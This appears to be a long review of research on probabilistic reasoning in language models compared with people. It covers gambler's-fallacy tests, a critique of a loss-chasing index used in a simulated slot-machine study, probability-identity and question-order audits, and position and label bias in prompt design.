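When the models reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. When told to choose a letter with probability 1/3, Haiku never chose it. A model that always picks the more likely letter misses the nine targets by an average of at least 2 × (1 + 10 + 25 + 33.3)/9, or 15.4 percentage points. The six models missed by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 points. People tend to make a different error, choosing each option about as often as it is likely.

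However, the models interpreted the instruction correctly. When Foster gave them a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, they compared the number with π and chose accordingly. Their average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

In another version, each model made ten decisions in a row under the same probability, and the prompt listed its earlier choices. A control run used the same ten decisions without the list. For π = 1/2, the letter that the prompt named with probability π received these shares:

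| Model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 88% | 65% |

The list moved five of the six models close to one half, but those five switched letters in 80–99% of steps. Nemotron switched in 41%. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's 48. A fair coin gives that split in 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or about 12 of every 48.

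A model could keep the totals equal without alternating, so balance and alternation need separate checks. If five Js and five Fs are in random order, each letter after the first differs from the one before it with probability 5/9, or 55.6%, because five of the other nine letters are different. The average is therefore five switches in nine steps. The five models averaged between 7.2 and 8.9 switches, so keeping the totals equal does not explain their behaviour on its own.

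Alternation explains much of the balance. Ten strictly alternating choices always split five-five. A source that switches with 90% probability at each step splits five-five in about 65% of ten-choice sequences, and one that switches with 99% probability does so in about 95%.

The unequal probabilities show quota filling more clearly, because alternation cannot produce a share of one third. With π = 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12. The other four models kept choosing the likelier letter almost every time.

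The streak estimator cannot have produced these results, because the switching rate counts all nine steps in every sequence. It is less clear whether they show the gambler's fallacy, because the prompt specified the same probabilities for every decision but did not specify that each choice should be independent of the last. A model could reasonably have treated "probability 1/2" as an instruction to split the list evenly between the two options.

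### Predicting the next flip

Since a language model writes by predicting tokens, writing a sequence and predicting the next flip might seem to be the same task, but the results can differ. Van Koevering and Kleinberg put short histories into the prompt and read off the probability that the next flip was heads:

| Model | After four heads | After four tails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
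| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 53% | +4 |
| Gemma 2 | 27% | 21% | +6 |
| Llama 3 | 74% | 55% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 | 74% | 47% | +27 |

The experimenters supplied the streaks, so the small-sample bias does not affect these results. Only GPT-4 favoured a reversal after both kinds of streak. Gemma 2 favoured tails after runs of heads and runs of tails alike, so testing it only on runs of heads would have suggested the gambler's fallacy. The length of the streak also matters. GPT-3.5 leaned towards reversal after two identical flips, with a 32% chance of heads after two heads and 69% after two tails. All these figures come from one prompt wording per model, so they provide little evidence of how stable the pattern is.

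In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, assigned to the next flip. All of the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. As the prompt showed more flips of a biased coin, the probabilities generally moved towards the observed share of heads, with recent flips counting for more.

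This is roughly what Bayes' rule prescribes when the coin's bias is unknown. Someone who starts by considering every bias equally likely and then sees four heads in a row should put the chance of another at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. The same answer would be wrong if the prompt had said the coin was fair.

### Opposite biases in the same people

People also answer differently when asked to predict a coin flip than when asked for its probability. In *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events* (Bradley, 2024), 201 people saw sequences of 14 flips and knew that the coin was fair and the flips independent. In some rounds they bet on the fifteenth flip, and in others they estimated how often it would be heads, earning more for estimates closer to the true frequency.

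The bets followed the gambler's fallacy. When the flips appeared as a string of letters, each additional head among the last four lowered the chance of a bet on heads by about 5 percentage points. The frequency estimates went the other way, as if heads would continue, and each additional head among the middle four flips raised the estimate by 1.6 points. About a fifth of the participants answered 50% to every frequency question.

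Both errors can come from one belief. A person who thinks luck soon evens out expects a streak to end, but also finds a long streak too surprising for a fair coin and may conclude that the coin is biased. Bradley's participants seem to have expected a reversal when betting and suspected a biased coin when estimating. A researcher who compares a model's stated probabilities with people's bets could therefore find a difference that comes only from asking different questions.

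### When expecting a reversal is reasonable

Expecting a reversal is an error if the flips are known to be independent, but it can arguably be rational for someone still learning how the process works. Suppose the process could be independent, streaky or reversing. In the streaky process, the chance that a streak continues is 58% after one outcome, 66% after two and 74% after three. In the reversing process, the chances are 42%, 34% and 26%.

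Four flips of a fair coin can produce eight equally likely patterns, ignoring which side comes up first. Six fit the reversing process better than the streaky one, while the other two, HHHH and HTTT, fit the streaky process better. If all three processes start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the reversing process an average probability of 33.8% and the streaky process 32.6%.

The asymmetry arises because a reversing process keeps ending its streaks and so goes back to looking like a fair coin, while a streaky process keeps extending them and becomes easier to rule out. The gap is tiny after four flips, but in simulations with 50 flips of experience it is large enough to affect predictions.

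Suppose an observer who has just seen three heads gives the independent process a probability of 60%, the reversing one 25% and the streaky one 15%. The observer's probability of another head is then 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.15 × 0.74, or 47.6%. If the streak continues long enough, it becomes strong evidence for the streaky process, and the observer starts to expect more heads. Experiments have found that people also switch from expecting a streak to end to expecting it to continue.

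The argument depends on how the alternatives are defined. If the chance of a switch depends only on the last outcome, streaky and reversing processes are mirror images, and flips of a fair coin count equally against both on average. The argument also implies that the gambler's fallacy should be weaker in probability estimates than in bets, but Bradley found the opposite bias. Nor does it justify the fallacy in a person or model that has been told the flips are independent and accepts this. A test for the gambler's fallacy in a model therefore has to state that the flips are independent, because it can be reasonable to expect either reversals or streaks when given only a list of past results.

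## Bets that appear to chase losses

Loss chasing is betting again to win back lost money, often with larger stakes. It is a diagnostic criterion for gambling disorder. The gambler's fallacy can encourage it, because a person who thinks a win is due has a reason to keep betting. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reported loss chasing in language models, and a November 2026 revision introduced a new measure and more experiments. The new measure gives positive scores even to bettors who ignore their losses, but the added experiments support part of the claim.

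### The slot machine

The model starts with $100 and plays a simulated slot machine that pays three times the stake with 30% probability and otherwise pays nothing. A $10 bet returns $9 on average, so the best way to keep the money is not to bet. Before each round the model can bet or stop, and from the second round on it sees its recent results. Every stake is $10 under fixed betting, while under variable betting the model chooses a stake of at least $5.

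The revised study covers GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of five optional prompt instructions, such as setting a target or maximising the reward. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule.

With fixed betting, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5.4% (Gemma) to 72.3% (Llama) with variable betting. This comparison favours fixed betting, because a model that stakes $10 at a time has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average.

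### The loss-chasing index

The index uses the bet-to-balance ratio r_t, which is the stake in round t divided by the money the model has before betting. For all rounds that follow a loss, it takes the average of

max(0, (r_t − r_(t−1)) / r_(t−1))

If a model stakes 10% of its balance, loses, and then stakes 15%, that round scores (15 − 10)/10, or 50%. If it stakes 5% instead, the round scores zero, not −50%.

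One problem is that a loss shrinks the balance, so the same stake becomes a larger share of it. A bettor who always stakes $10 goes from betting 10% of $100 to 11.1% of $90, and the index records a rise of 11.1%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the index can rise mechanically.

The other problem is that decreases in the stake score zero instead of a negative number, so random changes produce a positive average. Suppose a bettor stakes either 10% or 20% of the balance at random each round, regardless of the results. The stake stays the same half of the time and falls from 20% to 10% a quarter of the time, and both cases score zero. In the remaining quarter it rises from 10% to 20%, which scores 100%, so the average is 25%. More variable stakes give higher scores, and a bettor who chooses between 5% and 50% at random averages 225%.

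Counting the falls as negative would not fully solve this. A fall from 20% to 10% is −50%, while a rise from 10% to 20% is +100%, so the random bettor would still average +12.5%. With the logarithm of the ratio, doubling and halving are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the average is zero.

The two problems add up when a bettor picks dollar amounts at random. These are the expected scores for the second round of a game that starts with $100:

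| Bettor who ignores the results | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| Always stakes $10 | 11% | 0% |
| Stakes 10% or 20% of the balance at random | 25% | 25% |
| Stakes $10 or $20 at random | 40% | 17% |
| Stakes $10 or $25 at random | 56% | 27% |

### What the raw scores can show

After a loss, the index averaged 58% across the six models under variable betting and 10% under fixed betting. After a win, the average was 28% under variable betting.

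The 10% comes only from arithmetic, because a model that has to stake $10 cannot chase losses with larger bets. The 58% comes from models that could vary their stakes, so a gap between the two figures would appear even if those stakes were random. Comparing losses with wins is fairer, since the model can vary its stake after both. But a loss makes the balance smaller and a win makes it larger, which pushes the two scores apart.

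The bettor who flips a coin between $10 and $25 comes close to both reported scores, so 58% and 28% are not evidence of a reaction to losses. The match doesn't show that the models bet at random, since other pairs of amounts give other scores. A null simulation that draws each model's stakes at random from the ones it actually placed would show how much of the difference remains.

The index also leaves out games in which the model stopped betting after its first loss, so stopping, which is the opposite of chasing, does not lower the score. The index covers 7,599 of the 9,600 games with variable betting and 6,350 of the 9,600 with fixed betting. The excluded games also include some with no losses.

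Staking a larger share of its money after a loss can even be sensible if the model has a target. Suppose the target is to turn $100 into $200, and the model always stakes just enough to reach it with one win. It first stakes $50. If it loses, it has to stake its remaining $50, so the ratio doubles and the round scores 100%. This strategy reaches $200 in about 45% of games, while staking $10 each time does so in about 25%. Half of the 32 prompts included an instruction about a target.

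The models' written reasons are more direct evidence, though still weak. In five of the six models, phrases such as "recover" and "win back" were 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points more common after losses under variable betting than under fixed betting. However, nobody checked the keyword rules against human judgments. One GPT-4.1-mini reply that Lee and colleagues list under loss recovery mentions the temptation to bet more after losses but warns that doing so can use up the money.

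### Equal maximum bets

To make the two betting rules more comparable, the researchers gave them the same maximum of $10, $30, $50 or $70. Under fixed betting every stake was the maximum, and under variable betting the model could choose any stake up to it. Three commercial models played 50 games in each condition, with all five optional instructions in the prompt. Bankruptcy was more common under variable betting for every model at every maximum, and in ten of the twelve comparisons the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The results for $70 were:

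| Model | Bankrupt, fixed | Bankrupt, variable | Games with any bet, fixed | Games with any bet, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 40% | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2% | 56% | 64% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 62% | 100% | 100% |

Larger stakes cannot explain these gaps, because the average stake was lower under variable betting. But the prompt matters, since two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule without the optional instructions.

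The two GPT models often placed no bets when the only possible stake was $70, which accounts for some of their low bankruptcy rates under fixed betting. Excluding games without a bet creates a selection problem. For GPT-4o-mini, it means comparing only the 18 fixed-betting games in which the model bet $70 with all 50 games under variable betting. Lee and colleagues compared games this way, also matching them by the total amount staked. Bankruptcy was higher under variable betting in all 24 comparisons, but they chose the thresholds for the total amount after running the experiment.

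Gemini bet in all 50 games under both rules, so its result does not have this selection problem. With variable betting, it staked less per round ($47.90 instead of $64.50) but played more rounds (an average of 5.9 instead of 2.9).

### Releasing the choice step by step

Variable betting lets a model choose its first stake and also change the stake later. To separate these freedoms, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B under four rules:

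| Rule | Bankrupt | Games with any bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model chooses one stake for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model can change the stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model can change the stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

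Letting the model choose its stake once made little difference to the bankruptcy rate. The rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could change the stake each round, and raising the maximum stake to $100 did not increase it further.

Refusals to play cannot explain this jump. When the model had to choose one stake for the whole game, it placed no bet in 13% of games. Even if all those games had ended in bankruptcy, the bankruptcy rate would have been only 18%. The same calculation for the fixed $70 stake gives 41%.

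The experiment is good evidence that the freedom to revise its stake makes this model go bankrupt more often, but it does not show that the model raises its stakes because it has lost. When the model could revise its stake, its average stake was lower than under the first two rules, and it played about eight times as many rounds as when it chose its stake once. Continuing to play is enough to cause bankruptcy in a game like this, since a bettor who stakes $25 every round regardless of the results and never stops will lose everything within 100 rounds in about 90% of games.

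Lee and colleagues attribute the bankruptcies to betting again after a loss rather than to large stakes. Betting again is part of what clinicians mean by chasing, but a model that would also have continued after a win isn't reacting to the loss. In the 2025 version of the study, the four commercial models continued slightly less often after losing streaks (76–80%) than after winning streaks (81–89%). In the main experiment, 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies under variable betting came on its first bet, when there was no earlier loss to chase.

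The effect also depends on what information the prompt includes about the game. In a separate experiment with five models and a $70 maximum, the researchers added a statement that playing loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best. The average gap in bankruptcy rates between variable and fixed betting fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. Gemini's gap fell from 20 points to 2, and Llama's from 76 to 40. Even with the statement, Llama went bankrupt in 47% of games with variable betting.

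### From the first version to the revision

The first version used an "irrationality index" with three weighted parts: the average share of the balance staked (0.4), the share of rounds after a loss in which the stake rose (0.3), and the share of rounds in which the model staked at least half its balance (0.3). Across the 32 prompts, this index correlated strongly with bankruptcy in every model (0.77 to 0.93). Part of that correlation comes from the definition, because a model can go bankrupt only by staking its whole balance. A model that stakes all $100 in the first round and loses scores 0.7 before it can chase a loss.

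The old loss-chasing measure counted increases in the dollar amount bet, so a shrinking balance alone did not raise it. By a similar count, the models raised their stakes 7–10% of the time after losing streaks and 14.5–22.0% after winning streaks. The first version therefore concluded that win chasing was stronger than loss chasing.

The revised index reverses the result, at 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. The revision also includes two more models, but the change of measure could produce this reversal even if behaviour stayed the same. The coin-flipping bettor with stakes of $10 and $25 raises the dollar stake in a quarter of rounds, whether it has just won or lost, but its revised index is about twice as high after a loss as after a win.

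Studies have found that people respond to losses in different ways, so there is no single human pattern to compare a model with. Banerjee, Noël and Chen (2025) cite a study of a commercial online game in which gamblers lowered their stakes and stopped more often after losses than after wins, though they also played faster. *Clean Slate* describes experiments by Imas (2016) in which people took more risk after losses that had only lowered their balance, and less risk after losses they had settled. Unless researchers say in advance which pattern they expect, they could call almost any reaction humanlike.

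The first version also claimed that the models had "developed human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". It identified 441 features in Llama's internal activity that changed how often the model stopped or went bankrupt when the researchers altered them. In the revision, the researchers built a direction in Gemma's and Llama's internal activity from the features that best predicted risky betting, but adding it did not change the stakes. Removing another direction, built from the difference between rounds with high and low bets, cut Gemma's average stake from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

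These results locate activity in the models that influences how much they bet. Any system that chooses stakes could have such activity, whether or not it is addicted. In Gemma, adding the direction raised bets more after a loss than after a win. But the researchers again measured bets as a share of the balance, and the same increase in dollars is a larger share after a loss because the balance is smaller.

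## Answers that vary too much or too little

Random changes in stake raised the loss-chasing index because the index counted rises and ignored falls. Random error can also distort probability estimates. The scale ends at 0% and 100%, so errors can only raise the estimate for something that never happens and lower it for something certain. Too little variation causes a problem when a researcher treats a model's nearly identical answers as random draws.

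### How random error shifts an average

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people follow probability theory but misread their own memories. To estimate the chance of rain, a person goes through remembered days, counts the rainy ones, and misreads each day with probability d. If the true share of rainy days is p, the average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

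At d = 0.1, a true 5% becomes 14% on average, a true 95% becomes 86%, and 50% stays the same. Unlike chance differences between small sets of answers, this shift towards 50% does not shrink with more estimates, because it affects every estimate in the same way.

The same error can look like other biases. If three outcomes are equally likely and exactly one will happen, each gets an average estimate of 36.7%, so the three add up to 110%. With two outcomes, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100%.

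Random error can also produce the conjunction fallacy, which is rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1983, people read about Linda, a former student activist. In some versions, more than 80% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. For an example with random error, suppose someone remembers 100 days, of which 10 were icy and 8 were both icy and windy. If they have a 10% chance of misclassifying each day (d = 0.1), their count of icy days averages 18 and their count of icy and windy days averages 16.4, each with a standard deviation of 3. If they make the two counts separately, the count of icy and windy days is higher about 31% of the time.

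In this simple account, however, the average estimate for "A and B" is never higher than the average for A, and the error rate cannot exceed 50%. Costello and Watts attribute the rates above 80% to features of the original task, and cite better-controlled experiments with rates between 10% and 50%.

Comparing averages is therefore a stricter test than counting errors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran this test on current models with newly written character sketches. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its high reasoning setting) rated each statement in a separate call, their average for "A and B" was below their average for the less likely part, as probability theory requires. However, in four of the setups tested, including one with GPT-6.1 Sol, the rating of "A and B" relative to that part was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage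 points higher with separate calls than with a single call containing all the statements.

### Combinations that cancel the error

Costello and Watts looked for sums and differences of probabilities that must equal zero, known as probability identities. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 40%, and both happen together with a probability of 20%. With d = 0.1, three identities give these results:

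| Identity | True values | Average estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plus B, minus "A and B", minus "A or B" | 50 + 40 − 20 − 70 | 50 + 42 − 26 − 66 | 0 |
| A, plus "B and not A", minus "A or B" | 50 + 20 − 70 | 50 + 26 − 66 | 10 |
| "A and not B", plus "B and not A", plus "A and B", minus "A or B" | 30 + 20 + 20 − 70 | 34 + 26 + 26 − 66 | 20 |

Each estimate contributes an extra d, so the total is the number of added terms minus the number of subtracted terms, all multiplied by d. This total does not depend on how likely the events are or how they are related. A bias in only one kind of question produces a different pattern. If somebody overrated only "A and B", by 10 points, the totals would be −10, 0 and +10.

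Costello and Watts first tested this on 83 people, who estimated the chances of Irish weather such as "cloudy and cold". Forty-nine percent of their estimates for "A and B" broke the conjunction rule, yet the first identity averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment with 66 people, identities with a surplus of two terms averaged almost exactly twice as much as those with a surplus of one.

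The evidence for a total of zero was weaker in that experiment. The first identity averaged −3.90 and another balanced identity averaged +3.82. Costello and Watts pooled them and reported a mean of −0.01, but pooling cancels deviations in opposite directions. Each average is about three standard errors from zero if its 594 values are treated as independent.

The identities also cannot show what pulls the estimates towards the middle. Somebody who answers 50% to every question gets totals of 0, 50 and 100 without any random error. Another possible explanation is the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person recalls a few examples and combines them with a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence. If the person recalls eight examples and adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", the average estimate is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as misreading at d = 0.1.

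### The identities applied to language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested eight such identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. Each model answered at temperatures 0 and 1, with five repetitions at temperature 1.

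As in humans, all four models deviated more on identities with more surplus terms. The larger models deviated less. The misreading formula fits this pattern, but raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the deviations only slightly, so random token draws cannot have caused most of them.

Zhu and Griffiths also found that repeated answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as they do in people. This is weak evidence of a shared process, because five answers can average close to 0% only if all of them are close to 0%. The results did not distinguish between misreading and the Bayesian Sampler as explanations, but Zhu and Griffiths preferred the Bayesian Sampler because they see a parallel between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference.

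Identities can rule out an even pull towards the middle, as a test of a newer system shows. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Exactly one of three labels was correct for each of 160 items, so the probabilities for "the label is X" should average 33.3%. Jev's averaged 38.0%. Misreading at d = 0.14 would explain this, but it would also lower the average for "the label is not X" from the correct 66.7% to 62%. Jev's average for those statements was about 67.4%, so the excess was mostly in its answers to "the label is X".

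Li and colleagues also sent every question twice to measure how much Jev's answers varied by chance. The sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times what this variation would produce.

Rewording a question several times is another way to separate random error from lasting error. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, and also for the separate probabilities from which it can be calculated. For example, the chance that a factory will close can be calculated from the chance that a news source is careful and the chances of closure if the source is careful and if it is not. The gap between the direct and calculated answers averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

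The gap between direct and calculated answers averaged 0.26 in size for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a log-odds scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero across three wordings, and the part that persisted was an estimated 0.11, which could be zero. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Averaging repeated answers would therefore reduce GLM's inconsistency but not most of Gemini's. On average, direct answers were slightly too high relative to the calculated ones in Claude Haiku 5.5 and slightly too low in Gemini, so the models did not share one humanlike bias.

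### Conjunction errors in GPT-5

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of 78 questions about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues had asked people the same questions shortly before that election. GPT-5 answered the set 553 times, each time as a participant with a given age, gender, education and home state.

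| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which it was above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average miss when two chances should add up to 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average miss when four chances should add up to 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |

This pattern fits the misreading account less well. Misreading at rate d should raise the sum of the four chances by 2d, so a miss of 0.1 points means d is at most about 0.05%. With so little misreading, conjunction errors should be very rare, but GPT-5 made them in almost a fifth of cases. The people in this experiment don't fit the simple account either, since their average miss of 125 points is larger than if they had answered 50% every time.

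But GPT-5's near-perfect sums may come partly from the design. Each prompt included the last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 estimated the second candidate's chance in a state, its estimate for the first was therefore still in the prompt, and it could have subtracted that from 100%. Some of the single-state estimates were no longer in the prompt for the later questions about two states, so those answers could more easily be inconsistent with them. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other memory lengths.

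They checked whether knowledge of the 2020 results explained the low error rates. When they asked 100 of the personas about unnamed candidates in 2028, the rates were even lower, at 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or".

Personas with more "and" errors also had more "or" errors (r = 0.97), while in people the two were almost unrelated (r = 0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism causes both errors in GPT-5, though they warn that the low error rates could have inflated the correlation. A simpler explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a model gives A 60%, B 30% and "A and B" 35%, which is an "and" error of 5 points, measured from B. If the model follows the rule that A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B", it must give "A or B" 55%, which is an "or" error of 5 points, measured from A. In a model that follows this rule, every "and" error comes with an "or" error of the same size.

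### False priors from near-deterministic models

Some methods assume that a model's answers are random draws from its beliefs. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) examined one such method, which psychologists had developed to discover people's priors. In the coin version, it works as follows:

1. A program reports that, say, seven out of ten coin flips were heads.
2. The model predicts the number of heads in 100 flips.
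3. The program uses the predicted share to generate ten new flips, reports the result, and repeats the process many times.

If the model draws each prediction at random from its beliefs after seeing the flips, the starting number eventually stops mattering and the predictions reveal its prior. But suppose the model always predicts the share of heads it just saw, such as 70 out of 100 after seven heads in ten flips. The program's random flips make the share wander until a round produces no heads or ten heads. After that, the model repeats the same prediction, either 0 or 100, in every round.

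After many repetitions, the results have one peak at 0% and another at 100%, as if the model had a prior that each coin always lands on the same side. Zhu and Griffiths had reported such a two-peaked prior for a language model in a 2024 study. But the procedure produces the same peaks in a model that only copies the observed share of heads. The expected number of heads stays the same from round to round, so a run that starts with seven heads out of ten has a 70% chance of ending at all heads.

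Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number, using six models at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting number almost exactly as this calculation predicts. The other models reached the same distribution from every starting number. Two Claude 3-generation models settled around 50% heads, and Llama 3.1 70B favoured low shares of heads.

GPT-4o ended close to 100% heads from every starting point because it avoided predicting zero heads, so a run could get stuck only at all heads. This doesn't show that it expected coins to land only on heads. Gemma 2 2B avoided predicting all heads and ended close to 0% heads.

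In a second task, the program gave a man's current age, the model predicted how long he would live, and the program drew the next age at random from 1 up to that prediction. All the models reached similar distributions from different starting ages. Cui and Yu interpret this as random decision-making, but a model that always answered "78" would also get this result, because the program supplies the random ages. Failing the test can show that a model is not sampling from its beliefs, but passing does not prove that it is. Repeating the same prompt shows more directly whether the answers vary.

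### The question-order equality

Survey researchers have found a regularity that can be seen only in whole distributions of answers. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes a September 1997 poll in which Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first.

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
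|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
| Gore honest and trustworthy | 60% | 68% |
| Different answers to the two questions | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Both ratings were 7 or 8 points higher when Gore came first, but the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions hardly changed. This can happen if the order turns some pairs of "no" answers into pairs of "yes" answers. The question-order (QQ) equality holds when the share of differing answers is the same in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites earlier work that found it held closely across 72 datasets.

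The equality drew attention because it follows from a model of judgment based on the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state of mind for the next. Ordinary probability theory doesn't require it, since different people answer in each order. But Kang proves that a simple repetition rule also satisfies it. Suppose the first-question ratings are 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, and people repeat their first answer 44% of the time and otherwise answer the second question independently. The second-question ratings are then 58% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, close to the poll. The equality holds because 28% of people give differing answers in each order, though this share is higher than the one observed.

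Satisfying the equality therefore doesn't show that a quantum model is correct. Repetition doesn't explain the surveys well in general either, because it predicts larger order effects when the first-question ratings are further apart, and the data showed almost no such relationship (r = 0.04).

### An audit with saturated answers

Kang tested the equality on one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were versions with other names, and five were new. Kang read the model's probabilities for two answer labels instead of collecting written answers, then placed each possible first answer in the conversation and read the probabilities for the second question. Kang repeated this with the questions in the other order and, where the labels were A and B, also swapped them.

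Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Asking the model to play a survey respondent barely helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way were saturated. The reading method passed its checks. Almost no probability went to anything other than the two labels, and sampled answers matched the probabilities in spot checks.

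Kang counted the equality as satisfied if the shares of differing answers in the two question orders were within 2 percentage points of each other. Thirteen pairs violated it and five satisfied it. These results are weak evidence of how the model forms its answers. If the model gives the same answers every time the questions are asked in a given order, its two answers either always match or always differ in that order, so the gap between the orders can only be 0 or 100 points. A model that always answers "yes" satisfies the equality and has no order effect. A model that answers "yes" twice in one order and "no" twice in the other also satisfies it, but has the largest possible order effect.

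The result could also depend on how the labels were assigned. For one pair, the gap was −56 points under one assignment of A and B and +92 points under the other, for an average of +18. Swapping the labels changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that used them. Kang did not generalise from this single model, and concluded that the audit could not identify a mechanism. The data also do not show whether the saturation came from training, the forced choice between labels, or genuinely strong preferences.

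### What repeated samples can represent

Asking a model the same question many times can show that it almost always gives the same answer, or precisely estimate the probability of each answer, but variation among its answers is not the same as differences between people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people always answer "yes" to a question and the other 40 always answer "no". A model that answers "yes" with 60% probability gives the same overall result. But if the question is asked twice, every person gives the same answer both times, while the model's two answers match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

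A person's answers to different questions also reflect the same outlook, but a model's answers in separate conversations do not. If a model matched the poll's ratings for whichever politician was asked about first, 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, and each question was asked in a separate conversation, its answers would differ in half of randomly paired cases. In the poll, they differed for about 22% of people, because many who trusted one politician also trusted the other. Asking both questions in one conversation allows the model's answers to be related, but the relation may come from the first answer influencing the second.

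Using several models or personas can make respondents differ more, but the researcher has to check that it does. Kang also warns that opposite order effects in different personas can cancel when pooled, so the group appears to satisfy the equality even though no single persona does. In the GPT-5 study, age, gender and education had no clear overall effect on conjunction or disjunction errors, so its 553 runs resemble repeated tests of one respondent more than tests of 553 people.

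## How the order and labels of options create and hide bias

Suppose a language model picks the first of two options 70% of the time, regardless of their content. This is a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. If a researcher always lists the humanlike answer first, the model picks that answer 70% of the time and seems to have a human bias. If the researcher lists it first in half of the prompts, the model picks it 50% of the time, the same as if it were guessing. The researcher can see the position bias only by splitting the results by order, because the model picks the humanlike answer 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second.

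Presenting each option equally often in each position and under each label is called counterbalancing. These are the results it would give for four different models:

| Model | Humanlike answer first | Humanlike answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Position bias only | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Humanlike bias only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both biases | 85% | 55% | 70% |

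The average correctly separates the two models with a humanlike bias from the two without one. But it cannot distinguish a model that compares the options and rates them equal from one that mostly picks whichever option comes first.

### Separating position from label

The first option is usually labeled A, so a preference for the first option looks the same as label bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or number. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied order and label independently. They showed a 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as five countries each, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. Each of 180 comparisons appeared in 32 versions, which combined five choices: whether the labels were letters or symbols, which label came first, which of the two answer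 sets came first, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer.

GPT-4 gave 5,447 usable answers and chose the first-listed set in 63% of them. The kind of label made a large difference:

| Labels of the two sets | First-listed set chosen | Favoured label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 54% | 74% (B) |
| % and * | 73% | 54% (%) |

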